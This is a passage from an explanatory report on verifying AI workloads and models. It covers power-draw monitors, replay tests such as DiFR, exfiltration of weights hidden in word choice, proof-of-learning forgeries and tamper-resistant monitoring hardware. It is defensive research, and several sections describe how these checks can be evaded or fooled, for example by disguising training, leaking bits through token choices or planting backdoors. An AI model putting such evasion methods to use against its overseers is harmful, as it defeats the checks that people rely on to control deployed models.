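If the operator has moved the stored data to the host's memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. In the experiments, this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds. The delay revealed that a language model with 72 billion weights did not fit in the GPU's memory beside the stored data.

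The memory test barely affected power use or the speed of other work, but it occupied most of the GPU's memory, which an operator normally wants for models. The puzzles that test the processor need to run continuously, and they noticeably increased power use and slowed the language models running beside them.

The tests are a promising way to detect an undeclared load on a GPU that is supposed to be idle or lightly used. But they don't distinguish training from inference, and the experiments used language models that were only answering questions. Monfared and colleagues also set no alarm thresholds and did not measure false-positive or false-negative rates, so nobody can yet repeat the calculation for 100,000 GPUs with their method.

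### Sensors outside the chip

A verifier can also avoid forged readings by measuring power directly. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU and took 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it was not trained on.

They then tested four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28–69%. For each disguise, the classifier learned from the others, and it detected at least 99% of the training in three cases and 48–88% in the fourth. Adding a check for the power dip during the weight update raised the fourth figure to at least 98%. This makes the probe better than once-a-second telemetry at finding brief updates, although the two studies used different workloads and disguises.

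The result may not carry over well to other work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to new recordings from an H200. One misclassified every window of prompt processing as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of those windows as training but missed one hidden training run entirely.

Kimpson's own monitor needs no examples of training. It learns what the declared work looks like, flags any window of readings that differs, and raises an alarm when it has flagged three of five consecutive windows. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

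The GPU raised one alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would send the verifier more than 11,000 alarms an hour. But one alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, and the GPU was active for only about half an hour of that time. The tests also used a single small model. A data centre that serves many models would have to declare and record a much wider range of work.

The reference recordings are the method's weak point. When Kimpson used a short recording from one day as the reference, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. If training runs during the recording, the monitor may later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers supervise the recording, spread it over several sessions and test the monitor with known training.

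Putting a probe on every GPU would be a lot of work. A meter on a building's power supply would be simpler, and Kimpson and colleagues found in simulations that two readings a second could be enough. The main difficulty is that training's rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down. A test for one fixed rhythm caught 98% of steady runs but only 23% of runs with moderate drift.

The method divides each five-minute window of readings into short, overlapping sections and measures the strength of each possible rhythm in every section. It then searches for a strong rhythm that doesn't change sharply from one section to the next. This detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Only one of the eight disguises hid training in a large share of windows, and its most effective version needed 93% more computation to train a model to the same standard. These results come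 from simulated data, and the simulated inference has not been checked against a real data centre.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much computation took place. A chip's power use is roughly

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A power meter measures only total power, which isn't enough to determine how many operations a chip performs. If 300 watts go to computation, the chip performs 300 trillion operations a second at 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation, but 600 trillion at half a picojoule. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

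Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how well power readings can rule out hidden work on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. In the worst case, a verifier using a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. If the verifier could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9%.

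A fast external sensor installed to detect training could also expose trade secrets. Rahman and Tajdari cite an experiment in which Maia and colleagues worked out the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. The two sides would therefore have to agree on what the sensor may record and who may see the recordings.

### Training, but of which model?

All these monitors detect how a chip is being used, but none examines the model. Kimpson's monitor, for example, flagged a training run even though the run discarded every update and left the model unchanged. Its alarm was also on almost constantly during undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

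The readings can also miss a real change, because an attacker may train the model elsewhere or edit a few weights directly. If a developer is allowed to train on the monitored machines, a training run that plants a backdoor can produce the same power and memory readings as an authorised one.

These monitors are therefore most useful on machines that should only run finished models, where any training is suspicious. Even there, an alarm doesn't show which model someone trained or what they changed. Finding that out requires other evidence, such as the results of re-running recorded work with the approved weights.

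## Can re-running the work show that the declared model did it?

Replay means rerunning a recorded computation on trusted hardware and comparing the results. Unlike a power reading, it can provide evidence about which model did the work. If a company says its approved model wrote an answer, a verifier with a trusted copy of that model can give the copy the same prompt and check whether it would have written the same words. Methods for replaying answers now work well in tests. Replaying training is harder, and researchers have repeatedly broken the best-known scheme for it.

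### Repeating a random choice

Language models generate text partly at random, so a second run would normally give a different answer. But software produces its random numbers from a seed, a starting number that always leads to the same sequence. If the provider records the prompt, the answer, the settings and the seed, the verifier can repeat the same random choices.

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Tomorrow will be" and has three candidate tokens. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so vLLM picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. With the invented scores below, it would pick "sunny" about 55% of the time, "warm" 33% and "mild" 12%.

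| Candidate | Provider's score | Random number from the seed | Provider's total | Verifier's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.10 | **2.12** |
| warm | 1.50 | 0.61 | **2.11** | 2.11 |
| mild | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With this seed, the provider's machine picks "warm" every time, as long as the scores stay the same. The verifier's machine computed a score of 2.02 for "sunny" instead of 2.00, which was enough to make it pick "sunny", even though neither machine is faulty.

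The difference comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 up to 101. On a GPU, the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, other people's requests can also affect which part the model uses.

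*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its highest-scoring token, and gave 80 different answers. The company also found a way to remove much of this nondeterminism when the hardware and software stay the same. A verifier could then check that the re-run gives the same result. But many providers use several types of GPU and their own software, so a verifier usually has to tell harmless differences from suspicious ones.

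### Scoring the differences

The verifier gives the model the prompt and the provider's whole answer together. In a single pass, the model computes which token it would have output at each position, given the provider's earlier tokens. This works better than comparing two complete answers, because one flipped token changes everything the model generates after it. It is also often three to five times faster than generating the answer, since the chip can process all the positions at once.

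The method that Karvonen and colleagues call Token-DiFR then gives each token a score, using totals from the verifier's machine:

score = highest total − total of the provider's token

In the example, "warm" scores 2.12 − 2.11 = 0.01, which rounding easily explains. If the provider had returned "mild", the score would be 2.12 − 0.20 = 1.92, which rounding is very unlikely to explain. A token that both machines choose scores 0. The verifier caps extreme scores, averages the rest over a batch of tokens, and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

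Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million output tokens for each configuration. The honest runs used different GPUs and different ways of dividing the model among them. The dishonest runs included one with the model's weights reduced from 16 bits to 4, one with the wrong seed, and one with a slightly higher temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's token choices are.

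A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's activations instead of its tokens. The table shows how well each method recognised the 4-bit copy of the largest model tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The AUC is the probability that a batch from the altered model scores higher than a batch from the unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column uses the same scale but counts only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of unaltered batches.

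| Method | Tokens per batch | AUC | AUC with under 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 |
| Token-DiFR | 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| Token-DiFR | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Activation-DiFR | 1 | 0.991 | 0.666 |
| Activation-DiFR | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 |
| Activation-DiFR | 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paper's abstract says that 300 tokens are enough for Token-DiFR and 2 for Activation-DiFR. A verifier who wants few false alarms should plan on about 1,000 and 4, respectively. Even 1,000 tokens is only a page or two of text.

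Token-DiFR needs more tokens because the 4-bit copy usually produces the same token as the original. It matched the verifier's token 93% of the time, compared with about 98% for most honest runs. Even a wrong seed left 85% of the tokens unchanged, because the model often assigns nearly all the probability to one token.

### What counts as an honest difference

The smallest changes were hard to detect in the largest model when the honest runs came from different types of GPU. When the temperature was raised from 1.0 to 1.1, the test had an AUC of only 0.77 after 10,000 tokens and did no better than guessing at a false-positive rate below 1%. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect such changes.

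Running the approved weights in a different program, from Hugging Face, also changed the results about as much as deliberately reducing the precision of the model's working memory. Although this configuration was honest, the researchers left it out of their main set of honest runs because including it would have made real changes of that size look normal. A verifier also has to decide which differences to tolerate, and an attacker can exploit those differences.

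An alarm also doesn't necessarily mean the weights have changed. The team checked five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, using roughly half a million tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more. At least two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older conversation format and older hidden instructions, which probably explains much of the difference.

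This sensitivity to software is useful for detecting tampering. If a verifier replays conversations with the approved instructions, a change like the one to Grok's prompt should make the answers diverge, even though the weights are the same. Replay could also have exposed the compiler error that affected Claude, if the trusted copy ran on software without the same bug.

Replay can also help detect a backdoor added to the weights after approval. The verifier doesn't need to guess the trigger, because any recorded conversation in which someone used the backdoor contains it, and the approved model would probably answer the same prompt very differently. But the verifier has to check that conversation, and an attacker may use the trigger only once. None of the DiFR experiments used a fine-tuned or backdoored model, so DiFR's detection rate for these changes is unknown.

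### Fingerprints of activations

Activations change slightly with almost any change to the weights, even when the model chooses the same token, but sending all of them would take thousands of numbers per token. In Activation-DiFR, the provider and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix. The provider multiplies its activations by the matrix, which reduces them to a fingerprint of, say, 8 numbers, and sends these with the answer. The verifier computes its own fingerprint and measures the distance between the two. This works because random projections approximately preserve distances.

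TOPLOC, an earlier method, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer. Karvonen and colleagues report that the original version used one threshold for all models and could not detect small changes such as quantisation. TOPLOC did much better with thresholds fitted to each model, but Activation-DiFR needed 25–75% less data to reach the same accuracy. In the hardest test, which used different GPUs for the original run and the re-run, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC.

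Both kinds of fingerprint show that the declared model processed a text, but not that it wrote the text. A dishonest provider could write an answer with another model, run the approved model over it and send the correct fingerprints. This wouldn't save the provider money, because it would still have to run the expensive approved model, but a saboteur might be willing to pay for both. Token-DiFR can detect this because it also checks the random choices, so the researchers recommend combining it with fingerprints where the stakes are high.

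### Why tests on outputs alone are weaker

Without the seed, a test can only check whether a set of answers looks typical of the declared model. *API-TAIL*, the statistical test described in the first section, works this way. Another such test, RUT, generates 100 answers of its own for each prompt and ranks the provider's choices among the likely ones. Karvonen and colleagues report that RUT could not reliably distinguish 8-bit copies from the originals, whereas Token-DiFR can within a few thousand tokens.

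Tests of this type are also easier to fool. One simple version measures how unlikely the answers are under the declared model. An altered model can pass it if the provider adjusts the temperature until its answers are, on average, as unlikely as the declared model's own. In the DiFR experiments, this made the simple test little better than guessing but barely affected Token-DiFR, because the seed leaves the provider few tokens to choose from.

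However, replay requires more cooperation. The verifier needs the weights, so ordinary customers can replay only openly released models. The provider also has to reveal the seed and how it picks tokens. Customers can avoid needing this information by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the random choices, but a dishonest provider could then run the declared model only for those requests. The experiments leave out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up answers in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Providers that use it would have to record how they arrived at each token.

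### Catching a server that leaks weights

Replay can also limit theft by a compromised server. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls the server running a model and wants to smuggle out its weights. The attacker hides pieces of the weights in the word choices of ordinary answers, and an accomplice outside collects them by sending the server requests.

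In the proposed defence, a separate server replays a random sample of the recorded answers. This depends on several assumptions:

- The replay server is honest, and the attacker can't predict which answers it will check.
- The log of prompts, answers and seeds is complete, and nobody can alter it.
- The attacker can't choose or influence the random numbers.
- No data can leave by any other route, such as the timing of replies.

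The replay server doesn't have to answer customers, so a provider could run it on slower, simpler equipment that is almost cut off from the network. That would make it easier to protect than the main servers. But someone who can alter the log before the replay server receives it can still defeat the check. Purpose-built network taps, the subject of the next section, could make the log harder to falsify.

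The strength of this approach is that the defender doesn't need to know how the attacker hides the data. At each position, the replay server works out which tokens it would accept as honest. If it would accept only one, the attacker can't hide anything there. If it would accept two, the attacker can hide at most one bit, and in general

hidden bits ≤ log₂(number of acceptable tokens)

Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, with one acceptable token at 98 positions and two acceptable tokens at each of the other two. The answer can then carry at most 2 bits of hidden information. Without any checks, each token could carry about 16 bits, or about 1,600 bits in all.

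Rinberg and colleagues measured this limit on four models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 real user prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. About 0.1% of honest tokens from the 30-billion-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, received the worst possible score, so they treated a low-scoring token as dangerous only if it was also far down the model's own ranking, and otherwise as merely suspicious.

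For this model, the checks limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what unchecked answers could carry, which would slow an attacker by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1 terabyte of daily traffic would take over 200 days instead of one. Kezins (2026) reports in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* that a more active attacker could reduce that factor to between 60 and 118.

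The paper gives a false-positive rate of less than 10⁻² (1%) in its abstract but 10⁻²% (0.01%) in its list of contributions. It has only charts, with no table of results to show which is correct. One chart's caption describes the false-positive axis as a percentage, which makes 0.01% more likely. If the replay server checks 10 million honest tokens a day, it would flag 1,000 of them at the lower rate and 100,000 at the higher one.

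### Adding up weak evidence

Even 1,000 flagged tokens a day are too many to investigate one by one, and a patient attacker can avoid obviously suspicious tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses this by combining evidence from many answers. Its monitor can check the total after every answer, for as long as the service runs, and keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below 1%.

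The monitor looks for answers that contain a mismatched token where the two leading totals on the trusted machine were far apart. Rounding often explains a mismatch at a near-tie, but seldom one with a wide gap. The researchers first measure how often such answers occur in honest use. The monitor then behaves like a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each new answer. The money changes by this factor:

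factor = 1 + λ × (A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is the honest rate, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets before seeing the answer. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 2. A suspicious answer multiplies the money by 2.8, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. In honest use, the average factor is

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

so the gambler doesn't gain on average. If an attack raises the rate of suspicious answers to 40%, the money grows quickly and would typically pass 200 after about 19 answers.

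The alarm sounds when the money reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 in a fair game has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the game lasts. This limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5%. The monitor allows another 0.5% for the chance that the measured honest rate was too low. It runs seven bets, each with a different definition of a wide gap, and averages the money so nobody has to pick the best definition in advance.

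The researchers tested the monitor on four models with 3 to 32 billion weights. The first attacker did not know the seed, so could not tell which mismatches would look suspicious. The monitor detected this attack in every simulated sequence of answers, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms in the honest sequences.

An attacker who knew the seed did much better by deviating only at near-ties. The monitor still caught this attacker on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 hidden bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor raised no alarm within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. Honest runs of that model have many mismatches with wide gaps, which makes an attacker's deviations harder to detect.

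At 0.03 bits per token, stealing a terabyte would take more than 260 trillion tokens. Stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500, or some 30 answers. This kind of monitoring is therefore much better at protecting a whole model than a small secret.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried raising an alarm at the first token that Rinberg's classifier labels dangerous. This flagged at least 98% of the honest sequences and never detected the attacker who lacked the seed. Rinberg and colleagues did not propose using their classifier this way and left open how to combine its results, but the test shows that this choice is crucial.

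The 1% guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the software resemble those used to measure the honest rate, and users' questions change over time. It also covers only one monitor, so a company that ran a separate one for each of 10,000 servers could expect up to 100 false alarms.

### Replaying training

Training takes too long to repeat in full, so a verifier has to check parts of it. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to do this under rules on large training runs. Firmware on the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in memory, in a form that inspectors could retrieve later. The developer would record the training data, the settings and, at regular intervals, the weights. Together, these records should account for every snapshot.

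The verifier can then pick a segment between two saved sets of weights, repeat the training from the first set with the recorded data, and check whether the result matches the second. If someone secretly fine-tuned the model in between, the result shouldn't match. Starting from saved weights also keeps rounding differences small, because they can build up only over one segment.

This idea builds on proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to let developers prove that they had trained a model themselves. The verifier repeats the training steps that changed the weights most and accepts small differences in the results. Other researchers soon exploited this tolerance. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang and colleagues (2022) created false training records that passed the checks and took less computation than real training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently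 More Broken Than You Think* (Fang and colleagues, 2023) described forgeries that needed even less computation and worked against more versions of the scheme.

These attacks would be much harder if the verifier could demand exactly the same weights. Ma and colleagues' comparison of faulty and healthy servers showed that this is already possible on identical hardware. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieved exact matches across three types of NVIDIA GPU. They calculated at higher precision than necessary, rounded the results, and recorded which way to round the close cases. Their largest model was GPT-2, with 117 million weights, so the method still needs testing on training runs that use thousands of chips.

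Exact replay leaves a forger no tolerance to exploit, but the recorded data could still be harmful. Exact replay also works only if the developer commits to the records before learning which segments the verifier will check, for example by handing over a hash of each saved set of weights.

### How many segments to check

Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments and 1% of them, or 10, are false. If the verifier picks segments at random and might pick the same one twice, the probability that n checks miss every false segment is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, this has to be at most 0.05:

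n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The verifier therefore needs 299 checks. A sensible verifier would not check any segment twice, which reduces the number to 258. The table shows how much the number of checks depends on the number of false segments.

| False segments out of 1,000 | Different segments to check for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 29 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 1 | 950 |

Checking 258 of 1,000 equal segments would take about a quarter of the computation of the original run. Dividing the run into 100,000 shorter segments would reduce this to about 0.3%, because the verifier would still need only about 298 checks if 1% of the segments were false. But the developer would have to store 100,000 sets of weights, which would take up 100 petabytes for a 1-terabyte model.

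Random checks are therefore good at finding widespread cheating, such as a large undeclared training run hidden among declared ones. They are poor at finding the tampering that matters most here, such as planting a backdoor, which may take only one segment. To be confident of catching that, the verifier would have to re-run nearly all the work or have some other reason to suspect the right segment.

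If 1% of a server's answers are malicious, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that 460 random checks give a 99% chance of including at least one malicious answer. They estimate that including at least 100 would take 12,460 checks, which is still a tiny share of a large service's traffic. These figures assume that every check of a malicious answer detects it.

### Proofs instead of replay

Zero-knowledge proofs, the alternative to attestation described earlier, would also spare companies and states from handing over their models for replay. The obstacle is how long the proofs take to compute. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system from 2024 that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, after 986 seconds of preparation.

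By one estimate, proving a 2,000-token answer this way would take about 18 days. This is probably too high, because it assumes a separate proof for every token, while a single pass can cover the whole answer, as it does in replay. Even the most efficient system discussed in *FlashProve-Next* is far slower than replay, which takes less compute than generating the answer.

Proofs of training are even further from practical use. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10 million weights. Large language models have thousands of times as many weights and train for many thousands of steps.

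### When the declared model is the altered one

Replay can't detect a backdoor that was in the model before approval, and neither can a hash or a signature. The verifier's trusted copy contains the backdoor too, so every score will be within the normal range. Scores will also be normal if an insider replaces both the model in service and the trusted copy.

Replaying training checks one stage earlier, but it has the same weakness. If an attacker has placed poisoned text in the declared training data, the verifier will repeat the training correctly and arrive at the same backdoored weights. The records are still useful if someone finds the backdoor another way, because investigators can retrain from an earlier snapshot without the suspect data and see whether the behaviour disappears.

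## What would purpose-built monitoring hardware look like, and how near is it?

Replay proves little if someone has altered the log of prompts and answers, as do power readings that the machine's owner can forge. Purpose-built hardware would collect this evidence without relying on the owner's machines. Nobody has fully built either of two rival designs. One puts a guarded processor next to the accelerator and gives it access to the accelerator's memory. The other records the traffic on the cables that connect the accelerators to the outside world, without modifying the accelerators.

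### A guarded processor beside the accelerator

The guarded-processor design is called flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) divide it into a guarantee processor, which monitors the accelerator's work and checks it against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the hardware from physical tampering.

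The strongest version puts the monitor on the only route by which data and instructions can enter the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne call this an interlock. It would work as follows:

1. The accelerator or its host declares each operation as it happens, for example that it is multiplying two blocks of memory and storing the product in a third.
2. The guarantee processor reads parts of the accelerator's memory and repeats a random sample of the arithmetic to check the declaration.
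3. It adds the operation to a log called a compute graph, which shows how each block of data came from earlier ones. Encrypted, authenticated links between guarantee processors let the log follow data from one machine to another.
4. It checks the log against the rules, such as a limit on the amount of computation.
5. It signs a certificate that the work met the rules, without revealing the model or the data.

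One check that Petrie and Aarne hope to develop would detect gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights during training. It would expose unauthorised fine-tuning on the monitored machines. A processor with access to memory could presumably also hash the loaded weights at any time and compare the result with the approved hash. Today's attestation usually measures the weights only at start-up.

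Repeating a sample of the arithmetic takes little hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest a guarantee processor about as powerful as one of the 192 computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, or roughly 0.5% of the chip. The log is a bigger problem. They assume that each accelerator runs 10 operations a second and that each operation takes 1 kilobyte to describe, so a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would add 1 gigabyte to the log every second. Ten operations a second looks far too low, because chips in the first section's example could run through a whole language model up to 100 times a second, and every layer needs several operations. The log could be thousands of times larger unless the software could record repeated sequences only once.

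Encrypting the accelerator's traffic also takes computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 75 operations for each byte. For the fast links between H100 GPUs, which carry 900 gigabytes a second, the share of the chip's arithmetic capacity would be

900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

Encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory would take about 11%, and encrypting the slower link to the host would take about 0.5%. An interlock is therefore easier to build further from the chip, where there is less traffic, but there it has less direct access to the weights. The table shows the main options.

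| Location | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator chip | Direct access, and signals that are hard to tamper with | Needs the manufacturer's help and years of redesign |
| Inside the memory stacks | Direct access to the weights, and the ability to save snapshots | Today's HBM has little or no programmable circuitry |
| Network card | Carries the traffic between servers, and other companies can make a replacement | Has to handle up to 800 gigabits a second |
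| Server management module | Easy to replace | Off the main data route, so its readings are easier to fake |

Memory is the best place to look for altered weights, and memory manufacturers are already trying to add small processors to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for speed. Petrie and Aarne suggest using such processors to take snapshots and recheck computations. For now, they consider the network card the most promising component for an outside team to modify.

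An add-on card could also read GPU memory through a server's expansion slot, but as of 2025 NVIDIA's confidential computing blocked other companies' devices from doing so. An operator would have had to choose between such a card and confidential computing, which attestation relies on.

### An enclosure that reacts to tampering

A monitor's owner could open the server and cut the monitor's wires. FlexHEG's enclosure would have a fine conducting mesh in its walls, and drilling through the mesh would change its electrical resistance or capacitance. Other sensors would look for lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and sudden changes in temperature. A battery would keep them running when the power is off.

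After an alarm, the device could erase its secret keys. It could also destroy the accelerator by discharging capacitors into it or igniting a reactive material on the chip's surface. Petrie and Aarne think this is necessary only if the hardware has to enforce rules about future use. An enclosure that shows visible signs of tampering is enough to verify past use if inspectors visit and the owner wants to avoid being caught.

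IBM and Private Machines already sell small security processors in enclosures with the top rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard. An accelerator is much harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and any opening for air or coolant could also let an attacker in. An enclosure around a whole rack would be simpler to fit, but technicians would need to open it more often for repairs. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat even the best enclosures available today.

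### Following one request through the retrofit

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that inspectors could add to existing data centres. The system would treat a group of accelerators, perhaps a few hundred, as a sealed unit. Every cable leaving the unit would pass through a network tap, and guards and sensors would make sure data had no other way out.

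Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a recipe. The taps record the exchange as follows:

1. The request enters the unit and the answer leaves over the same cable, mixed with other customers' requests, file transfers and engineers' logins.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets. It does not interpret the contents, so it has no information about where the recipe begins or ends.
3. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two. The prover, who runs the data centre, and the verifier each receive a copy and note the time.
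4. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
5. The prover keeps the traffic and writes an index, for example that a certain range of hashes contains the answer to request 17.

The verifier now has a fixed record of the exchange but can't read it. Some weeks later, the verifier happens to pick those hashes for a check:

1. The verifier sends its challenge over a one-way link to a sealed evaluation environment inside the prover's data centre.
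2. The prover supplies the matching traffic, the index entry and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
3. At least three separate groups of computers receive identical copies. The prover trusts one group, the verifier another and a third party the third.
4. Each group hashes the traffic, compares the results with the recorded hashes and puts the request and answer back together.
5. Each group then runs the declared model on the request and checks whether it gives the recorded answer. It also checks whether the model is on the approved list and whether the use was permitted.
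6. If the groups agree, the environment releases a short verdict to both sides.

If someone had secretly fine-tuned the chatbot, the approved model would probably give a different answer in step 5, subject to the limits of replay described in the previous section. The taps make replay much harder to cheat, because the prover has committed to every answer before learning which ones the verifier will check. An altered model loaded from outside would also have to cross a tap, and the prover would have to explain up to a terabyte of traffic, but fine-tuning inside the sealed unit would leave no such record.

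A failed check doesn't always mean cheating. The prover fails the challenge if it can't produce traffic that matches a recorded hash. If the model gives a different answer, the cause could be tampering, false settings or a technical fault. If the groups of computers disagree with each other, the environment releases nothing. The two sides would have to agree beforehand how to investigate such cases, and Cankaya leaves that procedure open. It may be the hardest part to negotiate, because a state caught cheating would blame a hardware fault.

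The design relies on the prover's fear of being caught. Cankaya argues that a secret cheat is deterred when

probability of detection × penalty > expected gain

A 5% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating if the penalty were more than 20 times the gain. Like any random check, this works better against a state that cheats repeatedly than against an insider who uses a backdoor once.

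Training is harder to monitor because the sealed unit would have to contain the whole training cluster, or the taps would have to work on the much faster links between accelerators. Cankaya suggests recording only random samples of that traffic, but engineers don't yet know whether optical splitters work reliably at those speeds.

### What could get past a tap

A tap that only copies traffic would miss information hidden in the timing of packets or in unused parts of their headers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a secure gateway that rewrites traffic in transit. The gateway sets unused bits to zero, holds packets for a few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule.

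Some header fields need unpredictable values, or attackers could hijack the connection. But whoever chose these values could hide messages in them. To prevent this, the prover and verifier each pick a random number and commit to it before either reveals theirs, and the gateway combines the two with XOR. If the prover picks 0110 and the verifier picks 1010, the gateway uses 1100. Neither side can steer the result, and both can check that the gateway used it.

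The table gives rough estimates of what a dishonest prover could still send out. The first row is for a single 100-gigabit link, and the others are for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs.

| Hidden in | Capacity |
|---|---|
| The number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | About 19 bits per window |
| The model's choice of words | About 40 million bits a second |
| Fake hardware failures in the middle of an answer | About 1,000 bits a day |

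The order of packets from different connections could carry far more information than the number of packets, so the gateway would also have to impose a fixed order.

Word choice is by far the largest leak in the table. Cankaya and colleagues assume 2,000 tokens a second per GPU and the 0.1 hidden bits per token that remain after the replay checks Rinberg and colleagues tested. At that rate, an attacker could extract a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. The previous section's estimate of 200 days was for far less traffic. Three days is the worst case, in which every GPU is fully busy and the attacker controls every answer. The taps depend heavily on accurate replay, because this leak would nearly disappear if replay matched every token exactly.

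The prover also has to store or reproduce everything the taps hash. Services that send answers one token at a time add about 200 bytes of packaging to each token, so this cluster could produce about 7 petabytes a day. Cankaya and colleagues still expect storage to be a negligible part of a data centre's costs.

A gateway on the outside cables can't detect hidden work whose results stay inside the sealed unit. Someone could train a backdoored model there and start using it later, and the verifier would have to notice the change from the model's answers.

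### Checking what is in memory

Memory challenges, which Cankaya treats as an optional addition, could reveal some of this hidden work. They measure how long a machine takes to answer a question about its memory, as in the test that Monfared and colleagues ran on a single GPU. Cankaya wants to run them over a network, on whole groups of machines.

One use of monitoring hardware is to check, by timing responses, that particular data, such as the approved weights, is where the prover claims. Ordinary memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, whereas fetching the data from another machine takes 1,000 to 2,000. On a carefully tuned connection, random variation in timing would be at most a few hundred nanoseconds, so the extra delay should be detectable.

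A correct answer to a challenge shows only that the approved weights are in memory. An operator with enough spare memory could keep them there to answer challenges while running an altered copy.

The other use deals with that problem. The verifier fills all of a machine's memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model, and checks the memory in the same way. The operator could then reload the approved weights through a tap, giving the verifier a known starting point. Filling a whole group's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its solid-state drives hours, so this would suit occasional checks. The machines must also be unable to store data elsewhere during the test.

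Amodo Design, an engineering company, has run early experiments on wiping memory. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet used timing over a network to distinguish one server's memory from another's.

### Can two rivals trust the same chip?

A hardware trojan is a hidden flaw that someone adds to a chip during design or manufacture. A guarantee processor containing one could sign false certificates or leak the secrets it is supposed to protect. The two camps disagree about whether rival states could ever rule this out.

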